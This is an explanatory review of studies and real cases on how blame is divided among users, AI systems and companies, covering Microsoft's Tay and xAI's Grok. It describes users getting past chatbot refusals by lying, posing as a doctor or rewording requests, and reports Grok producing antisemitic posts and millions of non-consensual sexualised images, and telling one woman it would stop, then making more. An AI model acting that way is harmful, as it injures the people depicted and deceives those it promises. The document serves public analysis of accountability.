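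Whether people call the AI a tool or a partner seems to matter less than who had control. Participants in the driving study called the assistant a tool and still gave it some responsibility. In the bank experiments the AI was a member of the team, and the human's share went up. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues) reports that people blame a human more for an AI system's error if that person merely had the option of taking over. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that blame for an AI-assisted mistake depended on who seemed obliged and able to prevent it, as the path model of blame predicts.

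### What this implies for a user who tricks the system

No experiment has compared someone who tricks an AI system into causing harm with someone who causes the same harm without AI. We can therefore only infer from these studies how people would blame the manipulator, but most of the inferences agree.

People blamed users less when an AI system had recommended the wrongdoing, helped with the task or made the choice for them. But the man who lied to a chatbot until it wrote threats thought of the threats himself, chose each lie and could have stopped whenever the chatbot refused. He should get about as much blame as if he had written them by hand. People also heavily blamed the user who openly ordered an AI to hack a bank, which suggests that having a machine do the work does little to excuse someone who means harm.

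People probably would not blame the user less for lacking the skill to do the harm alone, either. If a jailbroken chatbot writes malicious software for someone who cannot program, people would presumably give him no credit for the programming. But they did not blame Robin any less for putting in less work, and there is no obvious reason they would be kinder to someone who caused harm on purpose.

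The chatbot's initial refusal probably counts against the user. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, judges put the adviser's share of responsibility at only about 16 out of 100 when selfish people had ignored advice to be generous, compared with 36 to 38 when people had followed selfish advice. A chatbot that refuses and then gives in resembles both kinds of adviser, so its share might fall in between.

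People may care less about the lies themselves. If they see little wrong in taking a poem from ChatGPT without permission, they may also see little wrong in lying to a chatbot. The lies would then add to the user's blame mainly as evidence that he knew what he was doing.

The user may judge himself less harshly than others do. A refusal resembles Delphi's verdict of "unethical", which made people harder on themselves. But if the chatbot complies after he tells it a false story, he can treat its compliance as approval, which people used to excuse themselves.

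The prediction is least certain for users who push past a refusal without meaning harm. Suppose a chatbot refuses to give a blogger dosage advice, so the blogger pretends to be a doctor to get it, then publishes it without checking it, and a reader falls ill. The blogger is careless, like Robin, but has also ignored a warning. Observers would probably blame the blogger at least as much as they blamed Robin, unless they thought the refusal was so overcautious that anyone would have tried to get around it.

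## Whether a humanlike AI draws blame away from its maker

Companies often give their AI systems names, voices and personalities. Critics worry that this gives them something else to blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Organisations can also blame a system that has no personality. Joo recalls that in 2020 only seven of more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford's medical centre received doses in an early distribution of the COVID-19 vaccine. The centre's leaders attributed this to "very complex algorithms", and some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks."

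The worry is that people blame an AI system more when it seems to have a mind, and then blame the company less. The evidence that a humanlike AI gets more blame is fairly good, but the evidence that its maker gets less is weak and depends partly on how researchers measure blame. The experiments concern systems that cause harm or give bad service without anyone tricking them, so they are only indirect evidence about cases where users manipulate the system.

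### A robot with a guilty mind

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, such as knowledge that an act will cause harm. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people attribute such mental states to machines. They told 513 people in the United States about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontractor company or a robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't, and either heavy rain dilutes it or many people fall ill.

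Participants were about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the employee or the subcontractor did. They might have meant this loosely, as when people say that a car "wants" to change lanes, so the researchers also offered more cautious statements, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not prefer these for the robot. They considered the robot's action about as wrong as the employee's and blamed the robot only somewhat less.

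Stuart and Kneer worry that people could make a humanlike AI a scapegoat for its owners, users or designers. Their experiment did not test this, because participants judged only Jarvis, not the farming company that had put Jarvis in charge.

One result suggests a limit to scapegoating. Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas people usually blame a human more when the outcome is bad. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody is hurt, people look for a human who can answer for it. The drop was only just significant when the robot knew about the danger (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078), so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

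### A name, a dog and a favourite film

Joo's three studies measured blame for both the AI and its maker, using data from early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In Study 1, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service's AI labelling pictures of Black people as gorillas. They rated how far the AI had abilities such as planning, making intentional decisions and feeling emotions, then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government.

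The AI received only 8% on average. For each extra point of mind that participants saw in it on a seven-point scale, its share was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's about three points lower. The programmer's and the government's shares did not differ significantly. Surprisingly, seeing emotions and a personality in the AI predicted blame for it better than seeing an ability to plan. (One sentence in the paper says that people who saw feelings in the AI held the company more responsible, but the correlations show the opposite.)

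The company's share fell partly because the shares had to total 100%. But if the other three parties had given up responsibility in proportion to their shares, the company would have lost only about 1.4 points, so its share seems to have fallen by more than the fixed total required. This is only a correlation, and people who see minds in machines may also think differently about technology companies.

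In Studies 2 and 3, Joo varied how humanlike the AI was. Study 2 had 163 participants and used stories about an AI that distributes vaccines unfairly or censors important news. In the humanlike version of the vaccine story, the AI is a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. In Study 3, 101 people read about an AI that shows violent videos to a three-year-old. The humanlike version is called Tony, plays the guitar and "can make intentional decisions". That last detail also tells readers that the system really can choose.

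The humanlike AI got more blame in both experiments. Similarly, in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants gave an AI that makes art more responsibility when the story presented it as an artist rather than as an artist's tool.

The company received significantly less blame only in Study 3, where the shares again had to total 100%, and even that result is fragile. Joo tested for a difference in only one direction (a one-tailed test) and got p = 0.045. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.09. Joo also had not predicted which of the human parties would receive less blame, and comparing several makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance.

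Grammar alone can make an AI sound like an agent. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) told 122 American students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommends a dangerous cold remedy that puts several people in hospital and kills one. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error", and in the other the recommendation "was generated by" it. The table compares the average ratings with those from Joo's two experiments.

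| Experiment | AI: humanlike version | AI: plain version | Company: humanlike version | Company: plain version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, Study 2 (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Joo, Study 3 (share of 100%) | 10% | 6% | 23% | 29% |
| Petersen and Almor (scale of 1 to 100) | 50 | 49 | 72 | 69 |

Petersen and Almor conclude that students held the company less responsible when the wording presented the AI as an agent, although the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in that version. They base this on a statistical model that also includes each student's experience with AI. In that model, the effect of the wording and its interaction with experience have opposite signs, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that all students blamed the company less and that the drop was largest among experienced students. Their finding that students with little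 experience of AI blamed the AI more when it sounded like an agent is better supported.

### Newer tests

Companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots seem human, whatever the effect on blame. Mello and colleagues report two studies in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*. In the first, 309 people talked to a chatbot and trusted it more when its language was more humanlike. In the second, 430 people read about a home assistant that did both good and bad things, and blamed the assistant more when it was more humanlike.

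Mello and colleagues also report "strong evidence" that responsibility moves from the company to the AI. Participants who gave the AI more responsibility gave the company less, with a correlation of −0.68, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off. But this correlation doesn't show whether making an assistant humanlike shifts responsibility. Someone who thinks machines can be responsible might hold the company less responsible however humanlike the assistant sounds. If humanlike design protects companies, participants who read about the humanlike assistant should have held the company less responsible than those who read about the plain one, but the paper's abstract reports no such difference.

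The largest experiment found that humanlike language made little or no difference to how people assigned responsibility. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 718 Americans read several pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version described how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms.

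The researchers analysed the rankings with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that a change made no difference. For the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on any party's rank. For language models alone, it favoured no effect for the developer or deployer and was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

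This is the best evidence that humanlike language does little to protect companies, but it relies on rankings. If people already rank the company first, they could blame it a good deal less without changing its rank. Another 97 participants read alarming articles about AI catastrophes and became much more negative about AI's effect on society, yet the evidence still favoured little or no change in how they ranked the user and the company. The humanlike language also appeared in general articles, not in the stories about harm, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of media coverage of AI than about the effect of how a company describes a particular failure.

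### Blaming the machine and the company

Lima and colleagues found that people who blame machines do not excuse the machines' developers. Their 1,153 participants read about an AI system that rejects a job applicant or gives an emergency patient low priority, and in some versions the patient dies. They rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI, its developer and its user (the firm or hospital that relied on it) deserved. When the system gave the person's sex or race as its reason, participants blamed the developer and the user more, but their blame of the AI hardly changed.

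How much participants blamed the AI depended on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. The researchers sorted participants' written explanations for blaming or not blaming the AI into four groups, which could overlap. The table shows how many points higher or lower blame was among participants who gave each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Blame: AI | Blame: developer | Blame: user |
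|---|---|---|---|
| The machine made the decision or is to blame | +1.8 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| A machine cannot be blamed | −1.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| The machine followed its programming | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| People should have supervised it | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

(The differences of 0.1 or less were not significant, nor was the developer's −0.3.)

People who blamed the AI also blamed the developer slightly more than others did. Lima and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Some people may see the AI and its developer as much the same thing, and others may hold the developer responsible for the AI, as they would a boss for an employee.

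People who said that the machine had only followed its programming gave the developer the most extra blame. The table suggests that if such a person had pointed to the machine's own decision instead, they would have blamed the AI 2.8 points more but the developer only 0.2 points less. A company might therefore avoid little blame by making its AI humanlike so that people think less about the programming. This estimate is rough because participants explained their ratings only after giving them and may have been justifying them.

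These views may also be hard to change. Lima and colleagues told some participants that the AI had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, but this did little to make people see it as more autonomous.

The positive link between blame for the AI and blame for its developer conflicts with the strong negative link Mello and colleagues found. Both results come from comparing people who already held different views, so neither shows what would happen if a company made its AI more humanlike.

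Other experiments also give companies little reason to expect that a machine will draw blame away from them. In the service-robot experiment in *Users taking the blame?*, participants held the firm more responsible when the service failed than when it succeeded (5.7 against 4.6). The robot's responsibility rating rose from 4.6 to 5.0, but this difference was not statistically significant. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story, participants blamed the developer no less when the AI chose the crime itself, though the developer's conduct also differed.

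In court, a humanlike AI can protect its maker even less, because jurors cannot assign fault to an AI. The company could still benefit from blame leakage, but how much of a mind mock jurors saw in AI systems hardly predicted how much fault they assigned to an AI system.

### Saying that a chatbot "was fooled"

Suppose a company says its chatbot "was fooled" after a man lied to it until it wrote threats for him. Only something with beliefs can be fooled, so the phrase presents the chatbot as an agent with a mind. Elon Musk has described Grok in similar terms. None of these experiments tests the effect of that wording, and no published study appears to.

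The existing results don't carry over directly to manipulation cases, because they mostly concern an AI that sounds like the wrongdoer. Tony shows the violent videos, and Dr. A.I. makes the error. A chatbot that "was fooled" sounds more like a victim, and the user is the one who acted. Petersen and Almor describe an earlier experiment in which a Mrs. Smith starts a fire while reaching for a napkin. Readers blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, when they read that "she toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Saying that a man fooled a chatbot should likewise direct attention to the man.

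The phrase would probably also reduce blame for the chatbot. Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed Jarvis much less for using the fertiliser when Jarvis did not know that it polluted the water, and this was broadly true whether Jarvis was an employee, a subcontractor or a robot. A chatbot that has accepted a false story likewise doesn't know what its messages are for. The company would then present the chatbot as the user's victim, which is nearly the opposite of making it a scapegoat.

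User manipulation excuses the chatbot but not the company that made it, just as being drugged would excuse a bodyguard but not his firm. When Jarvis was a subcontractor, the blame it received depended on what it knew, and companies know that users lie to chatbots.

The phrase could still help the company by drawing attention away from how it built the safeguard. "Our filter failed to catch a false story" describes the same event but makes people wonder who designed the filter. If the results from Lima and colleagues apply here, thinking about the programming might add about half a point to the developer's blame on a scale of 0 to 6, so the choice of words would matter only a little.

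Researchers could test whether a humanlike AI draws blame away from its maker by giving everyone the same facts about a jailbreak and changing only one sentence. Some participants would read that the user fooled the chatbot, others that the chatbot agreed to write threats, and others that the company's filter failed. All participants would then rate the blame due to the user, the chatbot and the company on separate scales, and how easily the company could have prevented the harm.

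## Grok and Tay: companies that pointed to their users

Microsoft and xAI have both publicly blamed users after a chatbot misbehaved. The users who got Microsoft's Tay to post racist messages in 2016 did set out to manipulate it. Manipulation explains the behavior of xAI's chatbot, Grok, less well. The company's own instructions contributed to Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, and many of the people who had Grok undress women in photographs the following winter did so just by asking.

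### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay had the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24 and learned from the people who talked to it. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes how users goaded it into praising Hitler and had it repeat a white supremacist slogan. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan explained how to use a feature that made Tay repeat offensive statements. According to PCWorld, many suspected that the words "repeat after me" made Tay learn a phrase as well as say it. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours.

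This was user manipulation but probably not a jailbreak, since people were exploiting a feature, apparently without having to overcome a refusal.

Microsoft's explanation changed within a day. On the Thursday, a spokesperson told eWEEK that the cause was "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On the Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised. He still described a "coordinated attack", but said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse and made "a critical oversight" about this one. "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time," he added.

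In the path model of blame, Lee accepted that Microsoft was obliged to prevent the attack and more or less accepted that it could have. His only excuse was that nobody had foreseen the attack, and a company can use that excuse only once. Microsoft brought Tay back on 30 March and withdrew it permanently when it misbehaved again.

Microsoft's apology for Tay earned it some credit. Bryson (2016), a computer scientist, wrote in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that the company should have known better but "took ownership of their mistake". She contrasted Microsoft with Tony Veale, a Twitter bot maker who had told a conference that anyone who held him responsible for his bots did not understand agency.

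### Whom people blamed for Tay

Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, and found two main reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim, an innocent exposed to the worst of humanity. One wrote that if it takes a village to raise a child and the village is Twitter, the child will turn out to be a racist troll. Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to the machines in the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy do not report how many tweets fell into each group, so it is unclear how common each view was.

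Critics with experience of online harassment focused on Microsoft's decisions, which neither of these reactions did. The game designer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, wrote that designers have failed if they do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. Another critic, Sinders, called a bot that people can teach to be racist "a design flaw".

Microsoft already ran a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which had 20 million registered users, mainly in China, and worked well. Neff and Nagy take this as evidence that a chatbot's behaviour depends on the people around it as well as on its code. The comparison can be used to blame Twitter's users for ruining Tay, or to blame Microsoft for releasing a chatbot that learns from strangers on a network with a known harassment problem.

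Journalists covering Tay blamed its users more often than Microsoft. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) analysed 56 stories from 13 online newspapers in English and Spanish. Journalists held Twitter users responsible in 40% of the stories and Microsoft in 17%. A third of the stories described Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that abusers had harmed. Only 12% mentioned harm to women or to the ethnic and religious groups that Tay had insulted.

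We would expect this pattern if saying that a chatbot "was fooled" makes it look like a victim and directs attention to the user. But the sympathetic descriptions may not have caused the blame, because both could have come from Microsoft's statement about a coordinated attack. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues think the press largely adopted the company's account. Their sample starts in April, so it seems to leave out the first week of coverage. What journalists wrote may also differ from what their readers thought.

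Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues instead argue that everyone who interacted with Tay shares responsibility for what it became, but that only Microsoft must answer for it. They think users should answer for the messages they sent to Tay, but not for the ones Tay sent to others.

### "Too eager to please and be manipulated"

Nine years later, Elon Musk gave a similar explanation for Grok, which answers questions publicly on X (formerly Twitter). The table follows *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), except for the last row, which comes from a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog.

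| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4–6 July | Musk says that xAI has improved Grok significantly. The company adds an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". |
| 8 July | Grok associates Jewish surnames with "anti-white" activism, names Hitler as the best person to deal with it and calls itself "MechaHitler". |
| 9 July | Musk writes that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". |
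| 12 July | A statement from Grok's account traces the posts to particular lines in its instructions. |

Users played a part. Grok's remarks about surnames followed a post in which a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Another user then asked Grok to pick someone from 20th-century history who could best handle "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. The question was leading, and whoever asked it may have hoped for that answer. But it contained no false story, and the user did not have to talk Grok out of a refusal.

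Critics immediately blamed the new instructions. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* quotes Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who wrote that the changes had turned Grok into "an antisemitism machine". He pointed out that Grok had used the phrase "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames, hundreds of times. Manipulation by a handful of clever users could hardly explain so many uses.

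The statement of 12 July largely matched what the critics had said. It described "ablations", tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes, which identified three problematic instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to the statement, these instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever users had already written in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

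Grok went along with users so readily because xAI had instructed it to. If a firm is at fault for not warning its bodyguards about drugged coffee, it is more at fault for telling them to drink whatever strangers offer. Musk was partly right, since users' posts did set off many of the replies, but he left out the instructions that made Grok respond to those posts as it did.

xAI could still say that it did not foresee the result. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. That makes the failure easier to understand, but it is also a good reason to test new instructions before using them on a public account.

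Earlier in 2025, xAI had twice blamed its own staff. In February, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of its instructions. No user had manipulated Grok in either case. All three incidents involved Grok's instructions, which only the company can change.

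### Millions of images

In 2025, xAI also launched an image generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that in late December 2025, Grok began granting large numbers of requests to alter photos that other people had posted on X. A user could ask Grok to put a woman in a bikini, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

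Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* cites an analysis by the company Copyleaks, which thinks the trend began with adult performers who asked for sexual images of themselves. Other users then requested such images of people who had not consented. Interest grew sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. Their newspaper, the *New York Times*, and the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate each estimated how many were sexualised.

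| Estimate | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*: women | AI analysis of 525,000 images, with human checks on some | At least 1.8 million (41%) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate: men, women and children | Random sample of 20,000 images | Just over 3 million (65%) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate: children only | 101 images in the same sample | More than 23,000 |

The nonprofit counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, which partly explains its higher figure. Neither organisation could separate pictures of strangers from pictures people requested of themselves. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Even the lowest estimate amounts to abuse on a very large scale.

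When journalists asked xAI for comment, they got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X repeated this and said it removes such material, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police.

Musk's statement mentions only users, and it covers only illegal content. He promised no consequences for anyone in places where the law allows someone to make a bikini picture of a stranger.

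X then changed the product in stages. On 8 January 2026, it let only paying users create images with Grok on X, and the number of images fell considerably. About a week later, it said that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. After that, Conger and colleagues found, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. Baldocchi adds that after xAI had announced restrictions, the Associated Press could still use a free X account in California to make such images of other people.

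### Whether a plain request is manipulation

According to Chan, the request "put her in a transparent bikini" still worked on 6 January. The request involved no lie or persistence. Grok followed an order, like the one to hack the bank in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, so the user misused Grok but did not manipulate it.

Many of the requests did not conflict with Grok's safeguards. The polling company YouGov noted at the time that Grok had guardrails against nude and sexually explicit images, and that users were asking for bikinis and lingerie. Musk's picture of himself suggests that xAI did not object to bikini images in themselves. The company might reply that it never meant Grok to make them without the subject's consent, but users did not have to lie about consent if Grok did not check for it.

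Sexualised images of children are different because X said it had "zero tolerance" for them, so anyone who requested one was knowingly trying to get something the company forbade. But a rule in the terms of service does not block requests by itself, so a user who broke it may not have had to get past a safeguard.

The word "manipulation" fits what users did after the January changes better than what they did before. Someone who knows that Grok refuses requests for bikinis and asks for a leotard instead is trying to get around a limit. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Landers, Cuevas and Craig that users are very creative about evading guardrails. But X added those limits only after Grok had posted millions of images.

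The closest experimental evidence therefore comes from the version of the bank story in which the user orders the crime and the developer ignored its own safety tests. Participants blamed both heavily, and people may judge xAI and its users the same way.

### How governments responded

Governments also pursued both the users and the companies. India ordered X to act against offending users and to review how it governed Grok. Malaysia's regulator investigated users who had broken the law and said it would summon an X representative. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines then banned Grok. In the United States, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and 35 attorneys general of states and territories wrote jointly to the company about the harm to women and children.

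The European Commission's spokesman was blunter: "This is not spicy. This is illegal." Vergnolle (2026) wrote *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* on 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. She argues that Europe's existing rules on large platforms should already have helped prevent the scandal, because they require companies to deal with systemic risks. On that view, the Commission's investigation of Grok tests whether Europe can enforce the laws it has.

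In September 2026, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content* (2026), published in October, included an update on its investigation of Grok.

Investigators can find a company at fault in this way without deciding how guilty any particular user was. Such investigations suit a case with millions of images better than individual prosecutions would, but they do not compensate the people in the pictures, some of whom went to court.

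### St. Clair v. xAI

Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. Accounts of what happened to her differ in how they describe the roles of Grok and its users. St. Clair told Fortune (2026) that X users were turning her profile pictures into sexual images. Newsday reported her claim that Grok "allowed users to generate" them, including one made from a photo of her fully dressed at 14 that showed her in a bikini. Her lawyers, C.A. Goldberg, say that Grok "created and disseminated" the images.

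Experiments suggest that such differences in wording have little effect on how much people blame a company, but the wording matters more in a lawsuit. Baldocchi explains that courts have usually allowed claims over deepfakes only against the people who made them. St. Clair argues that Grok is a defective product, which makes the case about xAI's design choices as well as what users typed.

Ashley St. Clair also says that she asked Grok to stop making sexual images of her, and that it replied that it understood she did not consent and would produce no more, then produced more explicit ones. Grok's promise is weak evidence about what xAI knew, because a chatbot can promise something without anyone at the company knowing. But Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she also made public and private requests for removal. If those reached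 xAI's staff, the company could no longer say it did not foresee further harm to her.

xAI sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that the company later asked the Texas court to keep that case alive. Companies usually cite their terms of service to show that the user who caused the harm broke the rules. Here xAI used them against a woman in the pictures, and the dispute was about where she could sue.

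Other victims have argued directly that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, in a proposed California class action described in Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). A judge later refused to pause a California suit by women over Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Three teenagers from Tennessee have also sued, and Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects their case to test a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

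The British MP Jess Asato filed a High Court claim in June 2026 after users prompted Grok to make pictures of her in a bikini and, she says, a video of someone drugging her before a sexual assault. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, describes the central question as whether the user or the company that built Grok made the images. Asato can win even if the users were also to blame. She told the *Financial Times* that technology companies "should have put safeguards in place before they harmed women and children".

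### What people want AI tools to refuse

YouGov polled people in both countries in January 2026. The American survey, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), asked 1,133 adult citizens whether publicly available AI tools "should or should not be allowed" to do various things. It defined "undressed" images as ones that show people in underwear, lingerie or bikinis, without nudity.

| AI tools generating… | Britain: should not be allowed | Britain: should be | US: should not be allowed | US: should be |
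|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Undressed" images of children | 96% | 1% | 90% | 4% |
| "Undressed" images of adults | 87% | 5% | 80% | 9% |
| Realistic images of public figures | 72% | 12% | 63% | 18% |

Americans of different politics mostly agreed. Undressed images of adults drew opposition from 85% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% of Trump voters. Opposition might have been higher if the question had mentioned consent, since 89% said that AI tools should not be allowed to make sexually explicit content of adults when asked about content made "without their consent".

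These polls measure what people think AI tools should be permitted to do, not whom they blame when a tool does something it shouldn't. A respondent could want Grok to refuse all such requests and still think the man who makes one deserves all the blame, just as someone can favour limits on gun sales and blame only the gunman for a shooting. Other polls include direct questions about who is responsible.

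The results are relevant to obligation, one of the steps in the path model. If nine in ten people think a tool should not be allowed to make a certain kind of image, most of them probably also think its maker should stop it from doing so. That makes it hard for xAI to present the bikini pictures as an ordinary use of a neutral tool that a few people took too far.

YouGov also found that British opinion of Musk had barely moved since September, with 13% viewing him favourably and 73% unfavourably. His reputation was already so poor that it had little room to get worse, so the lack of change is only weak evidence that people did not blame him for the scandal.

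### The case for blaming the users

The companies have a reasonable case for pointing to their users. Users chose the women whom Grok undressed in images and decided how it should depict them. The experiments suggest that people blame someone who intends a harm at least as much as someone who carelessly makes it possible. If a company accepted all the blame, the people who behaved worst would escape it.

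X can also often identify the users who made the requests. They used accounts on its own network, and many asked in public, so X has a record of who asked for what. Limiting the tool to paying users should make them easier to identify, because payments can usually be traced.

The users had also broken the rules. A judge in a separate privacy case found that Grok's screens did not give people reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. But that ruling concerned a clause about where users can sue, and people don't need to read the terms of service to know that using Grok to undress a child in an image is wrong.

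Finally, legal risk makes good safeguards hard to build. Pfefferkorn told Landers and colleagues that the law has no exception for researchers who test whether a model will produce illegal images. Developers who look for loopholes before criminals find them could face prosecution. This is a serious excuse for some failures involving images of children, but a much weaker one for the bikini pictures of adults, because xAI's staff could have tested for those with photos of themselves.

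### What the companies could foresee and control

None of this shows that the companies were blameless. That depends on whether they could have foreseen the harm and prevented it.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, argues that xAI had a great deal of control. A company that makes an image generator decides:

- which pictures to train it on
- what standing instructions to give it
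- whether to rewrite users' requests before it acts on them
- whether to block images that a filter flags
- whether to publish the results automatically.

He concedes that companies have less control over the response to any single prompt. He also suggests that one of Grok's instructions, that "teenage" or "girl" in a request does not necessarily mean underage, made the problem worse. This is plausible, but he does not test it.

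His points about filters and publication are stronger. Grok already marked some images as unsuitable for work and made users click to see them, so the software had detected a problem and posted the images anyway. Someone who makes a fake nude in Photoshop also has to publish it himself, whereas Grok's own account posted the pictures on X. This makes it harder for xAI to say that it only supplied a tool.

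The best evidence of control is the effect of X's rule changes. The number of images dropped after 8 January, and a week later Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis. xAI could presumably have set the same limits in December. But the changes do not prove that xAI should have expected the trend, since many problems are easy to fix once noticed.

But xAI had several reasons to expect this misuse. "Nudifying" tools already existed, and the company had advertised Grok as an edgier alternative to chatbots with more safeguards. Ten years earlier, some users of the same social network had misused Tay, another chatbot that did as they asked. Even if xAI missed all of that, the pictures were appearing on Grok's public account, where journalists could count them.

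Microsoft also acted faster than X, shutting Tay down after 16 hours. X left image editing open to everyone for eight days after the surge began on 31 December. On 6 January, its head of product announced that four days of traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images. Withdrawing Tay was cheaper, though, because it was an experiment and not part of a paid product.

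xAI could blame manipulation more convincingly if someone now used a new trick to make Grok produce a picture it normally refuses to make. The company could then say, as Microsoft did about Tay's first day, that it had prepared for abuse but missed one method. It would have to fix the flaw quickly, because the same excuse would not work for the next picture.

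## What opinion polls say about company and user responsibility

In opinion polls, majorities of Americans and Britons want AI companies to be legally liable for harm their systems cause. Most Americans still do when the question mentions a user who does something terrible. But no published poll appears to describe a user who tricks an AI system into doing what it had refused to do. The questions concern users who misuse AI by unspecified means, people who follow bad advice, and systems that go wrong on their own.

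Pollsters use "responsible" in different senses and offer different answer choices, so the same public can seem to blame mainly companies in one poll and companies and users equally in another.

### A virus made with an AI model's help

The AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, taken on 12 February 2024, has the question closest to a manipulation case. The institute asked 1,103 American voters about a person who uses an AI model to help create a virus. Two-thirds (67%) would hold the company that made the model liable, and 13% would hold only the individual liable.

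A voter in the 67% could think the virus maker deserved nearly all the blame and still want the company to pay something. The result is therefore consistent with the bank-hacking experiment, in which participants blamed a negligent developer heavily but blamed the user who ordered the crime even more. The poll is good evidence that most voters don't think misuse fully excuses the company, but it is not evidence that they blame the company more than the user.

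The question, as the institute describes it, did not mention safeguards, so some voters may have imagined a model that explains how to make a virus to anyone who asks. Others may have imagined one that refuses until an expert spends weeks getting around its safeguards.

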